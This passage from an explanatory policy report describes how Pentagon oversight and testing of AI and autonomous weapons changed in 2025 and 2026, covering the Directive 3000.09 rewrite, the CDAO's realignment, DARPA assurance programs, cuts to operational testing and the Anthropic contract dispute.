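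Experts interviewed by Breaking Defense said that the flow chart and working group turned a vague process into one that program managers could follow, without adding major new restrictions. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, thought the aim was to give commanders and managers "a green light." The changes are a good answer to the complaint that nobody understood the rules, but a weaker one to the complaint about secrecy, because a clear procedure may still go unused and the Pentagon has not published even a count of the weapons reviewed.

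### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. It also ordered annual reviews, which put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out. The deadline passed on September 3. On September 23, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the two-stage review as current, and no revised or replacement text had become public by early December. Waivers are harder to track because the directive doesn't require the deputy secretary to announce them.

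The order worried Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced human judgment. He warned of friendly fire, civilian deaths and allies withdrawing access to their bases after an accident. An enemy might provoke such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Gallego copied the letter to Emil Michael, who as the Pentagon's chief technology officer holds the research and engineering seat in the review.

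Horowitz was less concerned about the rewrite, NOTUS reported, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress should use the occasion to put human judgment over the use of force into law. The Senate's draft defense bill would partly do this by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment, though it doesn't define that term. It would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report autonomous weapons incidents to Congress. A Senate panel had approved the rules by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

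A revision could address the difficulty of testing and reviewing AI that changes often. Wood and Hamilton explain that engineers may want to retrain a weapon's AI on fresh battlefield data, but testing the new version can take longer than building the next one. Small changes in training data can also shift a model's behavior in ways that are hard to trace. Under the 2023 text, a changed algorithm needs a new senior review if it differs "substantially" from the approved one, but nobody has publicly defined that threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a change in the weapon's operating state, for example through machine learning, would require retesting even without a new senior review.

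Wood and Hamilton would keep the review but start it earlier, by placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies while the weapon is being developed. This could prevent expensive redesigns, and it resembles the continuous testing that the Defense Science Board recommended in 2016. However, companies could ignore the advice, and someone would still have to decide when a retrained model counts as a new weapon. Pressure for fast decisions will probably increase, because the Pentagon wants its planned Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

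Others want to change what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors updating the existing definitions. CSIS, a Washington think tank, would go further and treat the whole "kill chain," the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

The wider definition could greatly expand the research and engineering office's power. According to NOTUS, troops have used commercial models such as Claude and ChatGPT to help identify likely targets in the war in Iran. If a person makes the final choice of target and an ordinary missile strikes it, the directive requires no senior review, however much the person relied on the software. Over-trust is a danger here too, but the under secretary has no vote on whether the software is used this way.

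### The division of work with the CDAO

The CDAO didn't exist in 2012, and the old directive gave no office particular responsibility for AI. The 2023 text divides the work as follows:

| Task | Responsible office |
|---|---|
| Testable requirements for the non-AI parts of a weapon | Research and engineering |
| Guidance on how to test a weapon's AI | CDAO |
| Monitoring a weapon's AI and cybersecurity, and advising the secretary | CDAO |
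| Testable requirements based on the AI ethical principles | Both |
| Common tools and infrastructure for testing AI | Both, with the director of operational testing |
| Approval before formal development | Research and engineering, with two other officials |

The office has a vote on an autonomous weapon, but the CDAO writes the main guidance on testing the weapon's AI. The CDAO has a seat on the working group but no vote.

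The boundary is hard to apply to an actual weapon. If a drone misidentifies a truck in dusty air, the cause may be the camera, the classifier or how the two work together. The research and engineering office is responsible for the camera's requirements, and the CDAO is responsible for guidance on testing the classifier. But the research and engineering office also oversees developmental testing of the complete weapon, which is probably why it published its own guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems in February 2025. The directive assigns nobody to settle disagreements between the two offices.

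The shared work on ethics is also difficult because some principles are harder to test than others. One principle is that AI should be "governable," which means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Engineers can test this by measuring how quickly an operator can stop a drone, with and without jamming. It is harder to write a test for the principle that personnel should use "appropriate levels of judgment and care."

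These powers were set out when the CDAO and the research and engineering office were separate organizations. The CDAO moved under that office in August 2025, but the published directive still lists the two offices' duties separately.

### DARPA's assurance programs

DARPA also reports to the under secretary, but it designs and manages its own research programs. Several of these programs have dealt with the same problems as the directive.

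Assured Autonomy, which began in the late 2010s and has since ended, concerned vehicles and other machines with learned components. Its researchers combined mathematical proofs made during design with monitoring of the machine in operation. Engineers were to use the results in an assurance case that they could keep updating.

One of the program's test cases was an experimental Boeing system for steering an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses a camera image to estimate how far the plane is from the centerline, and a controller steers it back. In 2020 Daniel Fremont and colleagues used a flight simulator to search automatically for conditions in which the system failed. They found some in which the plane strayed far from the centerline or left the runway. They worked out the causes and retrained the network, which removed several of the failures.

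A search like this can find faults but can't prove that none remain. Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford attempted a proof for the same taxiing problem in 2021. A camera image has too many pixels for existing proof methods, so they trained a second network to produce the image a plane would see from any given position. The combined network had only a few inputs, so they could prove that the plane would stay on the runway and move toward the center. The guarantee covers only images that the second network can produce, so an unusual shadow or a puddle might fall outside it. This problem would be much harder for a targeting system, because an enemy would be looking for the images that the engineers had left out.

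ASIMOV, a program DARPA started in 2024, deals with the ethical requirements that the directive assigns jointly to the research and engineering office and the CDAO. Its researchers are developing benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. They vary each scenario in many ways, for instance by adding civilians or making the commander's intent less clear, and examine how the system's performance changes. The program doesn't build weapons. If it succeeds, testers could report how difficult a situation can get before a system stops behaving acceptably, but people would still have to agree on what counts as acceptable.

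GARD, a DARPA program on defending AI against deceptive inputs, such as patterns that make a classifier misread an object, is the clearest case of a result reaching another Pentagon office. Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said in March 2024 that the CDAO had received some of GARD's tools. That doesn't show that anyone has since used the tools to test a weapon. The evidence that DARPA's results have reached the research and engineering office's own work is weaker. Holliday counted DARPA projects among the AI area's successes in 2024, but that only shows that the office was following them, and neither his slides nor Sablon's describe CaTE adopting a DARPA method.

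## What replaced the area in 2025 and 2026?

The Pentagon reorganized its AI offices before it dropped Trusted AI and Autonomy from its list of critical technology areas. On August 14, 2025, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg gave the research and engineering office "authority, direction, and control" over the CDAO, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise*. The CDAO, which had reported to Feinberg, now answered to Emil Michael, the new under secretary.

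Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* (2025) reports that Feinberg also told Michael to write an AI strategy for the department within 60 days, propose changes to the CDAO's charter within three months, and recommend within 120 days what to do with Advana and the Maven Smart System, two widely used data systems that the CDAO ran.

The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called the move "an effective demotion." The CDAO's predecessor had started out under the chief information officer, and Hicks had made the CDAO report directly to the deputy secretary to strengthen it. The Defense Innovation Unit, which works with commercial technology companies, had also once reported to the research and engineering office, and senior officials reportedly said that this "impeded its influence."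 Congress later ordered the unit's director to report directly to the secretary. Hegseth has since aligned the unit with Michael's office again, according to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense that the move would signal to the troops that AI wasn't a priority. Horowitz also thought it was risky, unless the services had already adopted AI so widely that they no longer needed a powerful central office. An unnamed defense official replied that the merger would create an "innovation engine" running from the laboratory to the battlefield. All three argued about how fast the military would adopt AI, and none discussed how the move would affect testing.

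### From 14 areas to six

Michael announced the shorter list in a video in November 2025. "Fourteen priorities in truth means no priorities at all," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *From lasers to logistics*. The six new areas are applied artificial intelligence, biomanufacturing, contested logistics (supplying troops under attack), quantum and battlefield information dominance, scaled directed energy, and scaled hypersonics.

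Trevor Tiedeman, an official in the research and engineering office, said Michael had judged the old areas by three criteria:

- whether they matched Hegseth's priorities
- whether they suited "sprints" with milestones, which would deliver a usable technology in 12 to 36 months
- whether they needed coordination across the department by an under secretary

Michael had a point about the old list, since the 2023 strategy repeated all 14 areas without ranking them. But the second criterion favors work that ends in a product. Assurance research tends to produce test methods and standards, and can be slow. The Army laboratory's negative result about its trust questionnaire was useful, but it would be hard to present as the result of a sprint.

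Work on an area could continue after it was dropped from the list. Tiedeman said the office would keep investing in technologies outside the six areas and would not reassign any of its principal directors elsewhere. It's unclear what this meant for Trusted AI and Autonomy, because Sablon, its principal director, had reportedly left eight months earlier. Some principal directors handled two areas at once, so a colleague may have been covering hers.

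None of the six new areas has "autonomy" in its name, but they include some autonomy work. Hegseth listed autonomy among the efforts under the new areas in January 2026, and Michael has since mentioned autonomous delivery vehicles under contested logistics.

On January 29, 2026, the office named a senior official for each area and put Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, in charge of Applied Artificial Intelligence. Stanley had worked for Amazon Web Services and led Project Maven, an early Pentagon effort to use AI in the field. His appointment made the post more powerful because he runs an office with its own programs and a role in policy, research and procurement, whereas Sablon had coordinated other organizations' projects. The office had not yet released a detailed plan for the sprints when it announced the appointments, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon names 6 appointees to lead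 the CTO’s top technology efforts*.

### What Applied Artificial Intelligence is for

In a 2022 memo, Shyu promised a focus on "evidence-based AI-assurance." Stanley is to lead the "adoption of data, analytics, and AI" for military advantage, according to the Department of War's *Senior Officials Announced for the War Department’s Six CTAs* (2026).

*Science and Technology Posture* (Michael, 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee on May 14, is the longest public account of the area. It lists three aims: helping commanders make better decisions faster, fielding systems that work at the tactical edge when communications are degraded, and using AI to predict the needs of logistics and intelligence. The second aim closely resembles Sablon's plan for AI that keeps working after an enemy cuts the network, so that part of her program survived at least as a goal.

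His main evidence of success was GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial language models. In five months, more than 1.4 million of the roughly three million people with access had used it, entering more than 65 million prompts. That is about 46 prompts per user, or roughly nine a month, so many people probably used it only occasionally.

Michael also described how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the platform to write an operations order for an exercise. Such an order can run to more than 2,000 pages and usually takes six to nine months. With GenAI.mil, nine writers finished it in six weeks. Michael did not say how many errors the order contained or how anyone had checked it.

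The passage on applied AI mentions neither assurance nor testing, though under hypersonics Michael praised the Test Resource Management Center for making flight tests more frequent. A statement to Congress on the whole technology program leaves out a lot, so the omission is weak evidence about what the office does, but better evidence of what Michael considered worth telling lawmakers.

### Testing in the AI Acceleration Strategy

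Hegseth's AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate when they inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding. In a speech reported by Air University, Hegseth said the department would treat barriers in testing as "operational risks."

Hegseth told Michael to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The board might be able to waive the senior review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, which is Pentagon policy, not law. Hegseth did not explain how the board's power fits with the deputy secretary's existing power to waive the review. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would write the existing review into law, according to the Arms Control Association. The board could not then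 waive it.

The strategy's unclassified text doesn't mention assurance or trust. It comes closest when Hegseth states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He doesn't define alignment, which usually means getting an AI system to behave as people intend. There is a reasonable argument for his position, since troops may die for lack of a system that is still in testing. But Hegseth applies it to military AI in general, and the balance of risks depends on the use. A bad meeting summary does little harm, while a weapon that misidentifies a truck may kill civilians.

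He also wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. That may be enough time to test a model for drafting letters. For weapons, the deadline would worsen the problem Wood and Hamilton described, in which testing one version takes longer than building the next.

Hegseth wanted to learn how AI performs through "continuous field experimentation," with feedback from operators within days and frequent updates. The Defense Science Board had also wanted continuous evaluation, but in addition to adversarial testing before fielding. Operators' feedback is a poor way to find rare failures. If a system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 uses, most people who try it a few dozen times will never see one.

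The strategy measures success by how fast the CDAO deploys a system, how often people use it and how it affects missions. The department is to base funding mainly on usage and mission impact. Usage is a risky measure if the goal is calibrated trust. In the invented drone example, the operator who always accepted the software's answer would have the highest usage but would be right less often than the calibrated operator. A good measure of mission impact would reveal the difference, but Hegseth left the CDAO to design one.

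The strategy's section on "Responsible AI" gave the CDAO 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity." By this, Hegseth meant that models should answer truthfully, without what he called ideological tuning. These benchmarks cover a different property from the one Sablon's program was studying, since an objective model could still fail when an enemy feeds it false signals.

### Has assurance work stopped?

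These documents do not abolish it. Hegseth told the CDAO to make its existing AI guidance consistent with the strategy, not to withdraw it. The defense official who spoke to Breaking Defense in August 2025 said the CDAO would continue to carry out all its duties under the law. The published directive still makes the CDAO responsible for guidance on testing the AI in weapons.

The research and engineering office's testing branch also kept working after the CDAO moved. It issued its guidebook on autonomous systems in September 2025, a month after Feinberg's memo. It isn't publicly known whether the CDAO's assurance programs have kept their staff and funding.

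### One official for speed and testing

The realignment affected assurance mainly by putting the two offices that share duties for testing AI weapons under the same boss, Michael. He oversees the branch for developmental testing and, through Stanley, the people who write guidance on testing a weapon's AI. DARPA and the Test Resource Management Center also report to him. He votes on autonomous weapons before development, runs the board that removes barriers, and receives monthly reports on how fast AI projects are moving.

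Michael defends the arrangement as a way to end duplication. He told Congress that the innovation organizations had worked with "disparate strategies," wasting effort and failing to get technology to troops, and that each area now has one accountable leader. His argument is fairly strong for testing too, because he can now settle disputes between the CDAO and the research and engineering office, which the directive had given nobody the authority to do, and Congress knows whom to question.

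The drawback is that a bad test result will delay a project Michael is supposed to speed up. He may still act on the result, because he would also be responsible if the weapon failed in combat. But if he doesn't, the tester has less protection, because the tester and the project both report to him. The old arrangement was only a partial safeguard, since the CDAO's main job was always to deploy AI. An operational test office outside Michael's control was supposed to provide the stronger check.

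### The cuts to independent testing

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational tests of major weapons. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons. It reports directly to the secretary of defense and Congress, so it doesn't depend on the officials who develop or buy the weapons.

Hegseth cut the office on May 27, 2025, before the rest of the reorganization. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

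Hegseth's plan cut the office's staff by about half, from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader), according to Military Times (2025). Authorized civilian posts fell by 76%, from 126 to 30, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). Authorized posts usually include vacancies, which probably explains much of the difference between the two percentages.

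The office also shortened its oversight list from 265 programs to 173, but the number of programs per authorized civilian post still rose from about two to almost six.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. Its staff said they had received more programs, including some in fields they didn't know well. They thought the military was now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The testing office also had trouble getting test data for about two months after Hegseth ended a support contract.

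The auditors were especially concerned about the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route for buying weapons. Staff feared the services could use it to avoid some tests. As of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such programs, according to Senator Warren's office. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these programs.

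These figures cover all kinds of weapons, so they don't show how many AI systems went unscrutinized, but they weaken the argument that independent testers can compensate for the concentration of duties under Michael. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and other lawmakers asked Hegseth in August 2026 to reverse the cuts. They also wanted him to restore the office's unclassified annual reports, which had disappeared from its website by July 31.

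The Senate's draft defense bill would give the same office the new job of ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, the Arms Control Association reported. The Pentagon had asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

### The dispute with Anthropic

After taking over the AI portfolio in August 2025, with new authority over AI contracts, Michael read the department's agreements with Anthropic and other AI companies and concluded that Biden administration officials had signed them carelessly, according to his account in Pirate Wires (2026). He then took a leading role in talks with Anthropic, as described in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Turns to Ex-Uber Executive in Anthropic Feud Over AI* (2026).

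Anthropic refused to allow its model Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use," a phrase that Hegseth's January strategy had required in all AI contracts within 180 days. Michael said the disagreement over weapons followed a debate about using AI in Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He added that the military was developing procedures to allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

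Fortune (2026) reported that after the talks failed, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. On March 4 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which bars military contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Anthropic called this a punishment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

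The dispute was about who decides where a model may be used. If suppliers can't set limits, the only limits are the law and the Pentagon's own rules, so the quality of the Pentagon's reviews and tests matters more.

### The position in December 2026

The Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, after Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Existing programs were to continue "uninterrupted." The new term doesn't mean that the office has more advanced technology, and existing AI regulations still apply.

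Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's redesigned website lists only two leaders, Stanley and his deputy, Andy Mapes, whereas earlier versions named more officials. The Pentagon also declined to confirm who was running the Maven Smart System. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that this "isn't a minor detail," since troops and Congress need to know who is accountable for the software. The lack of disclosure is awkward because Michael had justified the reorganization partly by clear accountability.

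No new name for the Applied Artificial Intelligence area has become public. Trump's order covers official websites and job titles, so a new name would not be surprising.

Responsibility for autonomy moved again on June 29, 2026, when Hegseth created a manager for unmanned systems. The manager reports to the deputy secretary and gets only administrative support from the research and engineering office. According to the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), the manager directs most work on small and medium-sized drones, robot boats and ground robots, along with their autonomy and swarming software. The largest acquisition programs are exempt.

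The manager approves programs, decides when a system is ready for mass production, oversees its operational tests and can halt its fielding. The manager must also get drones to troops as fast as possible, so the conflict between speed and testing now exists in this job too. The manager also sets safety certification standards for these systems, although the published version of Directive 3000.09 still gives oversight of them to the under secretary.

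As a result, several organizations share responsibility for testing autonomy:

| Organization | Reports to | Role in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering office | Secretary and deputy secretary | Oversees developmental testing and its standards |
| Super Intelligence Office | Under secretary for research and engineering | Writes guidance on testing the AI in weapons |
| Manager for unmanned systems | Deputy secretary | Oversees operational tests and sets safety standards for most unmanned systems |
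| Operational test office | Secretary and Congress | Independently oversees operational tests of programs on its list |

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command may change this again. Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026. It would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Owen West, who is on leave from his job as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the planning and reports directly to Hegseth rather than to Michael. Vincent reported that West and his deputy wrote a memo on November 30 setting a deadline of January 7, 2027, for sending Trump a nominee for commander.

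Congress must approve any new combatant command, and the Senate committee had proposed a similar command for robotics in June. West and his deputy wrote that if no law passes, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has. The deadlines that Vincent described cover career fields for robotics specialists, talks with Congress about buying equipment, and the choice of commander, but not who will test the command's weapons.
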